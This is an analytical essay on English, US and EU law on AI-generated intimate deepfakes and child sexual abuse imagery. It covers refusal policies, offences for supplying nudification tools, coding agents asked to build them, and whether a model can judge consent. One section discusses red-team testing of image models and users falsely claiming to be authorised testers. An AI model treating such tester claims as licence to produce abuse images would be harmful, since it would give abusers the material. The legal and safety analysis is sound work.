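The approximate figures for 2024 follow from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), which puts the 2025 total 14 per cent above the previous year's. If that is right, the number of still images fell by about a third, and videos account for the whole increase. The Home Office factsheet highlights only the videos, which rose by 26,385 per cent from a very small base. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the rise in reports instead. A report can cover one picture or a web page full of them, so the number of reports can rise much faster than the number of images.

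The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* puts 65 per cent of AI-generated videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43 per cent of videos made without AI. But AI-generated videos made up only about 5 per cent of the 63,682 criminal videos the analysts assessed in 2025. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court reasoned that artificial images would drive real ones off the market if people treated them as interchangeable. There is little sign of this displacement so far, although the figures cannot rule it out.

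These counts cover only the material analysts found, so they exclude images that stay on someone's laptop. As the technology improves, analysts may also mistake more AI images for photographs of real abuse and leave them out of the AI count.

The number of still images rose again in 2026. Analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*. The same article cites research by the Childlight institute showing that reports of AI-related child sexual exploitation rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Childlight's data director warned that better detection and reporting may explain some of the increase.

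Many of these images involve real children. The National Crime Agency's *New guidance for parents and carers* describes criminals who took pupils' pictures from a British school's website, used AI to make more than 100 sexual images of them and tried to blackmail the school. Children also report such images themselves. According to the child-safeguarding body ESCB, a helpline for removing sexual images of under-18s received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025.

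### What a refusal rule has to know

Consent is irrelevant, so a model mainly has to judge whether the person shown appears to be a child. This is easier to check than consent because the model can judge it from the image. If a realistic image shows an invented character who looks 12, English law treats it as showing a child even if the user says she is 25, and the model should too.

People who look about 18 are harder to judge. A model should refuse when in doubt, because refusing too often denies some adults a lawful picture, while refusing too rarely produces abuse images. An edited photograph of a real 17-year-old who looks 22 is harder still. If the result appears to show an adult, English prosecutors could use the creation offence for adults, which does depend on consent. A developer that bans all sexual edits of real people does not have to work out the person's age.

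An AI system usually cannot determine whether an image depicts a real child. A face that seems invented may belong to a child whose photograph the user has, or may resemble a child in the training data. The English offences and section 1466A don't depend on whether the child is real, but the image's protection under the US constitution can.

In the United States, a crime-only system would also have to judge community standards and artistic value before it could refuse on legal grounds, because *Ashcroft* protects non-obscene sexual images of invented children. Probably no developer would want its model to make that assessment.

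That helps to explain why every major developer bans the whole category. OpenAI considered allowing lawful adult erotica because there is a market for it, but a mainstream company has almost nothing to gain from sexual images of children that happen to be legal somewhere. As with intimate deepfakes, a complete ban works in every country. Here it also removes the need to determine whether the child exists, and it keeps the company from producing illegal material on its own servers. Refusal is especially important here because fingerprint matching cannot catch a newly generated picture.

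A ban on making these images should not stop a model from discussing them. A parent whose daughter has received a faked nude of herself needs to know how to report it, and a model that refuses to help, as if the subject were forbidden, leaves them worse off.

### Testing a model without committing a crime

A tester who checks a developer's safeguards by trying to get a model to produce an abuse image may commit a serious offence if the model produces one. In England, a legitimate reason can be a defence to possessing or distributing these images, but not to making them. Someone charged with making one can argue that it was necessary to prevent or investigate crime, and there are exceptions for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom. A company could try to use the crime-prevention defence, but it would have to persuade a court after the fact.

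The UK government acknowledges in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A minister confirmed to the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The risk of prosecution also discourages tests for intimate deepfakes of adults, because creating one is now a crime.

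The government's solution is a scheme of authorised testing, which Hanson (2025) introduced to Parliament in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The scheme also covers intimate images of adults and extreme pornography. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations can set conditions, impose fees and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but ministers can then authorise individual organisations without another vote.

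The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child safety charities could become authorised testers and check models before release. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The power allows testing but does not require it, so a careless developer can choose not to apply.

The scheme became law in April 2026, but it does not seem to be operating yet. Only some of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force in June, and ministers do not appear to have made the testing regulations. Until they do, no company can use the new defence. If a user tells a model that he is an authorised tester under the scheme, the claim is probably false. Once authorisations exist, a developer would do better to give real testers separate access than to have its public model rely on users' claims to be authorised.

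The delay is awkward for a British company that sells an image model in the European Union. The EU's new ban requires the company's safeguards against abuse images to be demonstrably effective, but testing them directly is risky under British law.

Congress does not appear to have created a comparable scheme. Section 1466A gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but it does not cover producing them. *Anderegg* is unlikely to help developers either, since it protects possession in a private home and a company's testing takes place at work.

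## Offences for making or supplying the tools

A man in England who uses an app to undress a colleague in a photograph commits the creation offence. Until June 2026, the company that sold him the app probably committed no offence. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* changed that by adding sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66I criminalises making or supplying a tool for producing purported intimate images. Another offence, section 46A, covers tools for producing child sexual abuse material. A prosecutor can prove either offence without showing that the tool ever produced an image.

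### Section 66I

The offence applies to anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" to generate these images, or supplies or offers one for that purpose. A "thing" includes programs, services and electronic information, so it could be an app, a website, a chatbot or a file of model weights. It need only be for "facilitating" the creation of the images, so a program that just prepares photographs for a second program could count, and perhaps even a written guide. As with the creation offence, the images must be of real people, so a tool that can produce only images of invented adults falls outside the section.

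The test of purpose is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the accused made or supplied the thing for that use. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, describes this as strict liability, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the accused intended or knew. Suppose a founder sells an app that removes clothes from photographs, and sincerely believes that customers will upload only pictures of themselves. His belief does not prevent a conviction, though it might reduce his sentence. A company charged with creating an image can usually answer that nobody there meant to make it, but a similar lack of intent is not a defence to making or supplying the tool.

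Consent matters only to the defence. The government's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) explains that the offence also covers generators of consensual images. A studio that commissions a tool so that its performers can generate pictures of themselves may therefore need the defence, which would require it to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images of anyone without their consent.

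The memorandum justifies putting this burden on the supplier on the grounds that he knows what precautions he took, and that prosecutors would find it very hard to prove he took too few. That is fair for his own product. But he must also show that he took every reasonable step, and the Act doesn't list them. Having users tick a box to confirm consent is unlikely to be enough, since it doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. A supplier who checks prompts but not finished pictures could also fail if a court thinks he could have afforded to check both. Courts might look to the safeguards listed in the preamble to the EU's ban for guidance, though that list does not bind them.

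Section 66J adds defences for the intelligence agencies, for Ofcom, and for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The last defence could protect a researcher who builds a generator to train detection software.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison, six times the maximum for the user who creates an image. An offender who receives at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. Because the Crown Court can try the offence, attempting it is also a crime, and the six-month limit on starting a case in a magistrates' court does not apply. A programmer arrested with a half-finished nudification app may therefore be guilty of an attempt, but someone who tries and fails to create a single image is not.

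### Companies abroad, hosts and directors

English courts can already try British nationals for certain sexual offences committed abroad. Section 66I joins that list, and for this purpose a company or association formed under UK law counts as a national. If a British company's engineers build a nudification app in Lisbon, the company commits the offence even if Portuguese law allows it. An AI that follows only the law of the user's location would apply Portuguese law to the engineers and miss the English offence.

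The Act is less clear about foreign companies because it doesn't say where a supply over the internet takes place. A prosecutor could argue that an overseas company supplies its app in England when a customer there opens it. A developer who builds an app in Glasgow and never supplies it in England seems to fall outside both section 66I, which is part of the law of England and Wales, and the rule on British nationals, which covers acts outside the United Kingdom.

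Section 66K protects internet service providers, which it defines broadly enough to include app stores and code-sharing sites. They commit no offence by carrying traffic or keeping temporary copies. They may also store what a user uploads if they didn't know at the time that it was a generator and they remove it promptly once they know. The Act does not specify how many hours they have to remove it. It also does not address sites that run their users' models for visitors. The protection covers storing a model, but letting visitors generate pictures with it appears to go beyond storage.

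If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, section 66L makes that officer guilty as well. The section does not cover ordinary employees, but an engineer who writes the software may herself be guilty of the offence of making it.

### The offence for child sexual abuse image-generators

| | Section 66I | Section 46A |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Realistic intimate images of real people who appear to be adults | Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and prohibited images such as drawings |
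| Acts | Making, adapting, supplying, offering to supply | The same, and possessing |
| Main defence | The accused took all reasonable steps against non-consensual use | The accused did not know, or have cause to suspect, what the thing was |
| Maximum prison term | 3 years | 5 years |
| In force | 29 June 2026 | Not by late August 2026 |

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserts section 46A into the 2003 Act. Section 46A has no defence of reasonable steps, because there is no lawful version of the product for a supplier to protect. The knowledge defence is open to people who possess, supply or offer a generator, but not to those who make or adapt one. Another defence covers people who received a generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

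The two sections also differ in how they treat ordinary tools. A person can commit the section 66I offence by supplying an ordinary tool for the forbidden use, but section 46A covers supply only if somebody made or adapted the tool for creating abuse images. If a man sells an unmodified image model on a forum and recommends it for nude pictures of ex-girlfriends, section 66I probably covers the sale. If he recommends the same model for pictures of children, section 46A may not cover it, in which case prosecutors would have to charge him with encouraging or assisting other people's crimes. Parliament probably did not want the law on children to be narrower.

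The ban on possession is aimed at models that offenders have already adapted. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Home Office says offenders sell such models to each other, and that the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. Someone who downloads one of these models may not yet have made any images with it.

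Most of the Act starts on dates that ministers choose. In late August the government's legislation website still marked section 46A of the 2003 Act as not yet in force, and it is unclear whether ministers have commenced it since. Section 66I cannot be used in its place, because it covers only images that appear to show adults. Once section 46A starts, people who still have such a model from before will also be committing an offence. The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026) reports official guidance on other offences in the same Act, under which possession is a continuing act and people should delete what they have before the start date.

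An AI should refuse to help adapt a model to make abuse images even if section 46A is not yet in force, because making even one such image with the adapted model is already a crime.

### A nudification app

A dedicated nudification app is the easiest of the likely cases under section 66I. A reasonable person would know what it is for from its name, its adverts and its single function. Its developer has made a generator, and anyone who sells it is supplying one. The defence is available in theory, but it's hard to see what reasonable steps they could take without removing the reason people buy the app.

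Section 46A less clearly covers an app that undresses whoever is in the photograph. Such an app will also undress a 14-year-old, but the section requires it to be "for use for" creating abuse images and includes no reasonable-person test for deciding whether it is. An advert showing a school uniform would probably settle the question. Without such evidence, a supplier could argue that he made the app for pictures of adults and that some customers misused it.

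### A general image model with safeguards

Ministers' explanations don't settle whether the offence covers general-purpose AI models. Hanson and Levitt included "AI models" in their list of what it covers, but they described it as a ban on nudification tools and its targets as people who profit from victims' distress. The memorandum doesn't mention general-purpose models. Kingsley Napley (2026) reads the offence as aimed at software designed to strip clothes from pictures of real people. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), which introduces guidance for the police, also describes the tools as nudification tools. The guidance is non-statutory, so it cannot change the offence's scope. It appeared 108 days after the offence took effect, although the government had said the creation offence had to wait so that the justice system could prepare.

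The text protects a careful developer in two ways. If a developer's model refuses to produce nudity and its filters block what slips through, a reasonable person would not say that the developer supplies the model for making intimate images, even though a determined user occasionally gets one. In the same way, a knife shop does not supply knives for use as weapons. If a court disagreed, the same safeguards would support the defence.

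The developer would rather win on the first point, because the prosecutor must prove its purpose beyond reasonable doubt. A careless developer can make the same argument, which is the main weakness of section 66I. For example, a company might sell a general model with no filters and never mention nudity. It has taken no reasonable steps, but it needs the defence only if a reasonable person would think it supplied the model for intimate images. The EU's ban is stricter because it also covers systems without adequate safeguards if these images are a foreseeable and reproducible result.

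The phrase "all the circumstances" may allow an English court to move partway towards the European position. If a company learns that many customers are using its model to make nudes of real women, and then charges them for the feature, a reasonable person could conclude that it now supplies the model for that use. The Act doesn't specify how much misuse is enough, or whether the company's knowledge matters if it never encouraged the misuse. An "adult mode" would raise the same question, because a model that produces nudity on request looks more like a generator than one that refuses.

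The Home Office says in its factsheet that the section 46A offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets offenders who optimise models to create abuse material. That is a statement of policy, and the section itself contains no exemption for developers. A mainstream company should still be safe, because it didn't make its model to create abuse images. The explanatory statement to an amendment published by UK Parliament criticised this limit on the offence, noting that people could still use general-purpose models to create such images. The amendment proposed penalties for providers of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue.

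### A downloadable model that a stranger adapts

Suppose a company releases the weights of a general image model. A stranger fine-tunes a copy to produce realistic nudes of real women and uploads it to a model-sharing site, where someone else downloads it.

The stranger is guilty under section 66I when he adapts the model, even if he never shares it. If he wanted it only for private pictures of one colleague, he faces up to three years in prison for the tool and up to six months for each picture. The heavier penalty for the tool is odd, since the picture is what injures her, though the tool can produce thousands more. The site is not liable until it knows what it is storing. The man who downloads the model commits no offence under section 66I by having it, because Parliament left out possession. If the stranger had adapted the model to make abuse images of children, the man would be guilty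 of possessing it under section 46A, once that section is in force, unless he could show that he had no cause to suspect what it was.

The text is unclear about whether the company committed an offence. It supplied a general model, which the stranger turned into something else. But a prosecutor could argue that releasing a model anyone can easily adapt amounts to supplying a thing for "facilitating" intimate images. That argument is difficult under the purpose test if the company trained its model on little nudity and promoted it for other work. It would be stronger if the company had advertised the release as uncensored.

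The Act also does not specify the date as of which a court should judge the company's precautions, which matters because the company cannot add filters to copies that people have already downloaded. The fairest approach would be to judge released weights by what was reasonable on the day of release. However, a company that keeps the download page open continues to supply the model, so it may have to withdraw an old version once misuse becomes obvious.

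### When the agent's own task is the crime

Suppose a programmer in Bristol asks a coding agent to build a website that turns customers' photographs of women into nudes. The agent writes text and never handles an image. Before June, its work was at most preparation for crimes that customers might commit later, but now the work is itself the criminal conduct. The programmer makes a generator by instructing the agent, and he is guilty once it exists, even if the site never opens. A crime-only agent therefore has to refuse at the first instruction, even if its model cannot generate images.

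This offence is in one respect easier for an agent to apply than the creation offence. The agent has to judge how the project would look to a reasonable person, and doesn't need to know whether a particular woman consented or what its user privately intends. Much of the evidence is usually in the project's files, such as the product description, test photographs and adverts. But an agent that sees only the payment page may have no reason to suspect anything.

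Adapting an existing model is harder to judge. A user who asks an agent to remove the nudity filter from a downloaded image model might illustrate medical textbooks, or might want to make nude images of his neighbour. Whether the section covers these requests depends on circumstances that the agent doesn't know yet. The agent can sensibly start by asking what the change is for. The user may lie, but a reasonable person would also take his answer into account. If he says that he is building detection software, the crime-prevention defence could apply, though he would have to prove his purpose in court and the agent cannot check it.

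An agent can also help a lawful client comply with the law. If a company wants an ordinary photo-editing app, the agent can build it and suggest checks on its output, since the company may have to prove that it took every reasonable step. Testing those checks is itself legally risky until ministers authorise testers.

Requests that concern children leave almost no room for doubt. Apart from section 46A, the Act makes it an offence to carry out certain internet activity with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. According to the factsheet, this can include writing code or maintaining a website. An agent that fixed a login page for such a site would be doing part of the criminal act.

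### Nudification services in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not make it an offence to supply a tool, and American authorities have mostly used civil law against nudification services. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudification websites under California's law on unfair business practices. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. A bill introduced in Minnesota in 2025 proposed civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation by such a service.

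A city or a company can bring a civil case without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt, and a court order can close a website even when the police cannot reach its directors. But a coding agent that refuses only criminal work would not refuse because of a civil case. If a programmer in Columbus asked it for the same website as the man in Bristol, no federal offence of making or supplying a generator would apply. The agent would still have to refuse if he said customers would post the pictures to humiliate the women, because building the site could then amount to helping them commit a federal crime.

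## Consent and intent: what an AI system cannot check

A man in Cardiff uploads a photograph of a woman in a summer dress to an image model and asks for a realistic nude image of her. He writes that she is his girlfriend, that she is an adult and that she has agreed. He could be telling the truth, lying, or assuming that she agreed because she laughed when he once mentioned the idea. He could also have been fooled by a convincing message that her sister sent from her phone as a prank. The model receives the same photograph and the same words in all four cases. Under English law, he commits no offence if she agreed, or if the prank gave him reasonable grounds to think she had. If he lied or merely assumed, he probably does.

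### What the system can observe

A classifier can usually tell whether an image model's output looks like a photograph and whether it shows somebody in an intimate state. But the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* counts stored data as an image, so if a filter blocks a nude after the model has generated it, the user may already have created it. If the system refuses before it generates anything, the user has created nothing and so has not committed the creation offence.

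The system can only estimate who the woman in the photograph is and how old she is. It can't be sure whether she is the user's girlfriend, a colleague or the user herself. The English offence applies only to images of "another person", and the US Act exempts people who publish forgeries of themselves, so a user's claim that "this is me" matters as much as a claim of consent.

Under the English creation offence, the system and the court would both judge her age from the finished image. The US offences depend on her real age, and if she is 17, the man's claim that she agreed is irrelevant.

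The remaining facts lie outside the conversation. They include whether she consented, what the man believes and why, what he wants the picture for, whether it will harm her later and whether he has a reasonable excuse. An agent that can search the web might find that she sells nude photographs of herself. That could matter under the US Act, but it wouldn't show that she agreed to this picture.

However, a conversation can disprove consent more easily than it can prove it. If the man adds that she must never find out, that is strong evidence that she hasn't consented. Nothing he could type would be equally strong evidence that she has, because a liar could type it too.

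### The same facts under two laws

US federal law punishes publication, so in the table the man posts the picture publicly unless stated otherwise. The woman is an adult who has not publicly exposed what the picture depicts, and the picture is not a matter of public concern.

| Facts | English creation offence | US publication offence |
|---|---|---|
| She agreed to the image and the post | No | No |
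| She agreed to the image but not the post, which harms her | No | Yes |
| She agreed to neither, but he had good reason to think she had agreed to both; the post harms her | No | Probably not |
| She agreed to neither, and he believed otherwise without good reason; the post harms her | Yes | Probably not |
| He knew she had not agreed, and he keeps the image to himself | Yes | No |
| He knew she had not agreed, but he means no harm and she suffers none | Yes | No |
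| He knew she had not agreed, and he posts it to humiliate her | Yes | Yes |
| He knew she had not agreed but can prove a reasonable excuse for making it; the post harms her | No | Yes, unless a listed exception applies |

The two "probably not" entries depend on Miers's reading of the US Act, under which the accused must know that the person did not consent. If a court rejected that reading, both would become "yes". In England, posting the picture could also be a separate sharing offence.

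When the man makes his request, the system cannot check any of the facts in the left-hand column, and some of them, such as the harm, have not happened yet.

### Is his word enough?

An English court deciding whether the man's belief was reasonable would consider what he did to find out, and he can ask his girlfriend. A human retoucher given the same commission would need reasonable grounds of her own, which suggests what the test would require of the system.

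If she only asks the customer, she is relying on the person with the strongest motive to lie. English law dealt with second-hand assurances of consent in *DPP v Morgan* (1975), where three men accused of rape said the victim's husband had told them his wife would welcome sex and only pretend to resist. The House of Lords held that an honest belief in consent was a defence even if it was unreasonable, but upheld the convictions because no jury would have believed the men. Parliament later required the belief to be reasonable, and the deepfake offences do the same.

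No court appears to have applied the test to a retoucher or an image model. But a stranger's unsupported assurance is probably not enough when the picture could seriously hurt the woman and one phone call might establish whether she consented. The retoucher would be in a stronger position if the customer were an established studio that had shown her the performer's contract.

Most further steps an image system could take would add little. It could ask the man to confirm his claim, which might make a careless user think again but wouldn't stop a dishonest one. It could ask for a screenshot of the woman's agreement, but screenshots are easy to fake. It could contact her directly, but he would have to supply the address, and he might give one of his own. If the address were hers and she knew nothing about the request, she would receive an unexpected message from a company asking her to consent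 to a nude image of herself. The most convincing evidence would be confirmation from an account that only she controls.

### Tools for recording consent

A consent record is a signed statement of what the person shown has agreed to. US federal law already requires producers who film sexually explicit conduct to check performers' identity documents and keep records of their ages, but those records don't establish that a performer agreed to a particular scene. A consent record can be forged, or signed under pressure from a partner. It also shows only what the person agreed to on the day they signed, so a system that relied on it would need a way for them to withdraw consent.

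Identity checks typically compare a document with a live picture of the person who holds it. They are useful if the woman depicted takes one herself. If only the man requesting the image does, the company learns who he is, which may deter him and would help the police, but it learns nothing about her wishes. The age checks that British law requires for online pornography don't establish her wishes either, because they concern the viewer. Companies that store identity documents alongside intimate images also create an attractive target for blackmailers.

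A likeness-permission feature lets people register their own face and decide who may use it. OpenAI included one, for ordinary videos, in the Sora video app it launched in September 2025. This rightly leaves the decision to the person depicted, but it protects her only if the system also refuses to depict anyone who has not registered. A controlling partner who has her phone might still be able to give permission in her name.

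Mainstream developers have little reason to adapt these tools for intimate images, because their policies ban such images even with consent. Specialist companies have more, because the EU's ban on nudification tools and the English offence of supplying them both pressure suppliers to establish consent.

Recording refusals may be just as useful as recording consent. In her response to a draft of Ofcom's guidance on illegal content, McGlynn objected that platforms would have to examine each post of an intimate image afresh, even when they already knew the woman had not consented to it. A generator that keeps no record of past conversations has the same weakness, because a user who is refused can start again and leave out the incriminating detail. A developer could keep a list of people who never want to appear in such images, but it would need their facial data to enforce the list.

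### Refusing everyone or trusting everyone

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 users ask for an intimate image of an adult and say that the person has agreed, and 7,000 of them are telling the truth. The developer can check consent with the person shown, but the check wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the true claims and accepts 5 per cent of the false ones.

| Policy | Consensual images refused | Images made without consent |
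|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | 7,000 | 0 |
| Trust every assurance | 0 | 3,000 |
| Check with the person shown | 700 | 150 |

Refusing everyone prevents 3,000 non-consensual images and blocks 7,000 consensual ones, compared with trusting everyone. Refusing everyone is better if one non-consensual image does more harm than refusing about 2.3 consensual ones. In general, if a share *p* of the assurances is true, refusing everyone is better when one non-consensual image does more harm than refusing *p*/(1 − *p*) consensual ones. If 99 per cent of users were honest, the break-even point would be 99 refusals.

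Refusing even 99 honest users to stop one dishonest one seems justified in most cases. A couple who are refused could take the picture with a camera, but a woman whose colleague makes a nude of her may never regain control of the image. The share of honest users would also fall once people learned that one sentence was enough to get the picture.

Crime-only law-following gives a different answer if the AI refuses only what is probably illegal. In this example 70 per cent of the requests are lawful, so an AI with no further information would grant all of them and make 3,000 non-consensual images. A test based on probability alone is therefore seriously flawed. The AI also needs to consider how bad a mistake would be, as a careful retoucher would.

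Platforms have a similar problem with pictures users have already posted. Section 192 of the Online Safety Act 2023 requires them to treat a post as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element, and no such grounds to infer a defence. They must use all relevant information reasonably available to them. Ofcom acknowledges in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) that in some cases firm conclusions about a user's state of mind will probably never be possible. It also lets platforms avoid the inquiry if their own terms ban more than the law does and they enforce those terms properly.

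*The Bypass Strategy* (2024) argues that the Act and Ofcom's guidance encourage companies to write rules broader than the criminal law, because judging intent and possible defences is unfeasible at the scale of a social network. Flat refusal by an image model applies the same strategy before the picture exists. In both cases, the broader rule also blocks lawful expression.

Flat refusal harms performers and other consenting adults. The consent requirement exists to give people control over intimate images of themselves, and refusal denies a performer that control because other people lie about consent. Telling her to use a camera is a poor answer if she wants generated images so that she doesn't have to undress in a studio. A refusal may also cost her money or send her to a less careful company.

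Her objection is strong against a permanent ban on every service, but weaker against refusal by a general model that has only the user's claim of consent to go on. In the example, moving from flat refusal to the consent check would allow 6,300 consensual images but also 150 non-consensual ones, or 42 consensual images for each non-consensual one. Many people would reject that trade-off, which suggests that the check would have to be much better than the invented one. The most promising exception is for adults who want pictures of themselves, because the system can compare a live recording of the user with the photograph and doesn't need to ask anyone else. Coercion would remain a risk, but a stranger could no longer get an image just by claiming that the person in the photograph had agreed.

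### Can a model believe that she consented?

The comparison with a retoucher leaves open whether a model can believe or intend anything. *Operational Agency* (2026) takes the view that software can perform a prohibited act but cannot have a guilty mind, because it is not sentient. A company can be guilty of a crime without having a mind, but on this view its liability still requires a culpable human whose intent a court can attribute to the company.

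*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes whether an AI system has beliefs as a largely empirical question. It depends on whether the system has stable internal states that play the role beliefs play in people, and what the system says may not reflect any such states. Evidence for such states includes research suggesting that AI systems form internal models of the world. That research is less relevant to the case of the man in Cardiff. A model may well represent where Cardiff is, because its training data mentions the city often, but its only information about the woman's wishes is one sentence that he typed.

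O'Keefe and colleagues argue that many of the mental states in criminal law are functional. An intention, for instance, may largely consist of a disposition to act in ways that further an end. They add that policy does not depend on settling the metaphysics, since a court could adopt whichever way of attributing mental states best protects people.

According to Lawfare, the participants in the 2025 Cambridge workshop discussed two ways of attributing mental states. Realists try to establish what the subject actually experiences. Interpretivists attribute whatever mental state best explains and predicts the subject's behaviour, an approach they associate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In a poll, the participants split evenly between the two for humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI. Many remained sceptical about attributing mental states to AI at all.

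An interpretivist could test the model in Cardiff by varying the request. If it makes the picture when the man says his girlfriend agreed, but refuses when he adds that she must never find out, then "it believed she had consented" reasonably explains its behaviour. If it makes the picture both times, that explanation fails, and the model is only responding to the word "agreed".

One element of the English offence is that the accused "does not reasonably believe" the person consents. If, as sceptics hold, an AI system has no beliefs, it always satisfies that element, as would a man who never thought about consent. Sceptics would have more difficulty applying the requirement to create the image intentionally. In the US Act, the difficulty is with "knowingly", which requires a positive mental state that a mindless system could never have.

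In England the belief also has to be reasonable. A court that accepted that the model believed the man would still have to ask what grounds the model had for believing him.

### Looking to the principal's mind

A court could consider the person behind the machine instead of the machine's state of mind. British law already takes this approach for platforms. Ofcom tells them that bots "are not alive, so cannot commit offences", and under section 192 a platform must consider the conduct and state of mind of the person who controls the bot, or who may be assumed to control it.

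Looking to the state of mind of whoever controls a program works well when the program posts the same advertisement every hour, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers the public. When Grok's account posted an altered photograph of a woman at a stranger's request, the company controlled the account but the stranger chose the picture. If the company is the controller, the state of mind that matters is probably that of people who had never heard of the woman. If the user is the controller, the platform has to infer his state of mind from a short prompt.

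Judging intent by the principal's state of mind works better for a court than for the AI. A court can hear from the woman and search the man's phone, and if he lied about her consent, his own guilty mind is enough to convict him. The AI has to decide before any of that evidence exists. It would be trying to obey a rule that depends on whether its user is lying, which it cannot check.

The approach also leaves a gap when the principal is innocent. Suppose the owner of an adult website asks an agent for pictures of invented models, and the agent bases one on a real woman's photograph that it found online. A real woman now appears naked on his site, but the owner did not know this and had no reason to suspect it, so he lacks the required mental state. If the agent has no mind, nobody has committed the creation offence.

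Developers might fill part of that gap. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses the scholar Ashton's proposal to look for indirect intent, which covers outcomes that a person foresaw but did not aim at. A developer that trusted every assurance in the invented example could be practically certain that some of the pictures would be non-consensual. But it would not know which ones, and a prosecution for creating an image concerns one picture of one woman. The paper also considers a lower standard, under which the law treats a designer as intending whatever was reasonably foreseeable, but calls this reasoning circular because it makes intention mean little more than foreseeability.

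### Replacing belief with a standard of care

The third approach drops the mental element. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could count as committing an offence if it performs the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. They would mark the offence with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human version, or put it in a separate criminal code for AI agents.

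*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) finds this kind of solution incomplete, because intent sometimes determines what is wrong with an act as well as how much blame it deserves. The objection applies to the English offence of sharing an image in order to cause distress, since only that purpose distinguishes it from ordinary sharing without consent. It has much less force against the creation offence, because Parliament deliberately removed the motive requirement and belief is already judged by an objective standard. Under an asterisked version of that offence, the test would be whether the AI took reasonable steps to establish consent, which is very close to what a human retoucher must do now.

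Lawfare's proceedings describe several proposals for deciding how careful an AI must be to count as reasonable. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would treat an AI as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems that do the same kind of thing. That standard is demanding and sensible for driving, but it could be far too lenient for making nude pictures from other people's photographs, because many of the services that do this exist to serve people who haven't asked for consent. A model that produced 3,000 non-consensual images from 10,000 requests might still fall below the combined rate and count as reasonable.

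In another proposal, the scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn considers the AI and its developer together. The more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the law would demand of the developer. This would reward a company whose model asks sensible questions and refuses when the answers are poor. But it might be too lenient on a company that never built a way to check consent, since good conduct by the model could not replace that check.

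Someone also has to decide what counts as reasonable in a particular case. The proceedings cite research by Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, that compares language models' judgements with people's. When human jurors decide whether someone was negligent, they give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, and the models he tested tended to do the same. On that approach, the major developers' practice of refusing such requests altogether would count heavily against a model that trusts the man in Cardiff. In a part of the market where nobody checks consent, however, jurors and models might accept the absence of a check as normal.

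*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out a way to divide responsibility that would rely less on any one standard. The developer could have a duty to ensure that its agent follows the law, the company that deploys the agent could be strictly liable if the agent breaks it, and users could be obliged not to use illegal agents. For intimate images, the developer and the deploying company would then have a reason to build a consent check or refuse all such requests. The man would remain responsible for his own lie, since he can find out far more easily than any company whether his girlfriend has agreed.

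## Models whose legal knowledge is out of date

An AI system that relies on old text can get the law wrong, even though the law is public. The law ought to be easier to get right than whether a woman agreed to a picture, which the system often can't find out. Suppose that in March 2026 a woman in Cardiff discovered that a colleague had just made a deepfake of her and kept it on his phone, and she asked a chatbot whether he had committed a crime. Creating such a picture had been an offence since 6 February, but a chatbot relying on text from 2024 would probably have told her that he hadn't committed a crime, because in 2024 only sharing the picture was illegal.

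### How a model comes to hold old law

A language model learns from a fixed collection of text, and people go on using it long after its training cutoff. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes this as a limitation of all legal language models. Even a law from shortly before the cutoff may be hard to learn, because there may be only a few weeks of commentary on it and many years of commentary on the old law. Until February 2026, people could accurately write that making an intimate deepfake of an adult was not a crime in England, and much of that text is still online.

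Old pages are also rarely marked as out of date. Before Parliament had passed the Crime and Policing Bill, the law firm Stephensons wrote that it was "not currently against the law" to upload pornography showing strangulation. That statement has been wrong since 6 November 2026. A model that learns it without its date may repeat it as current law.

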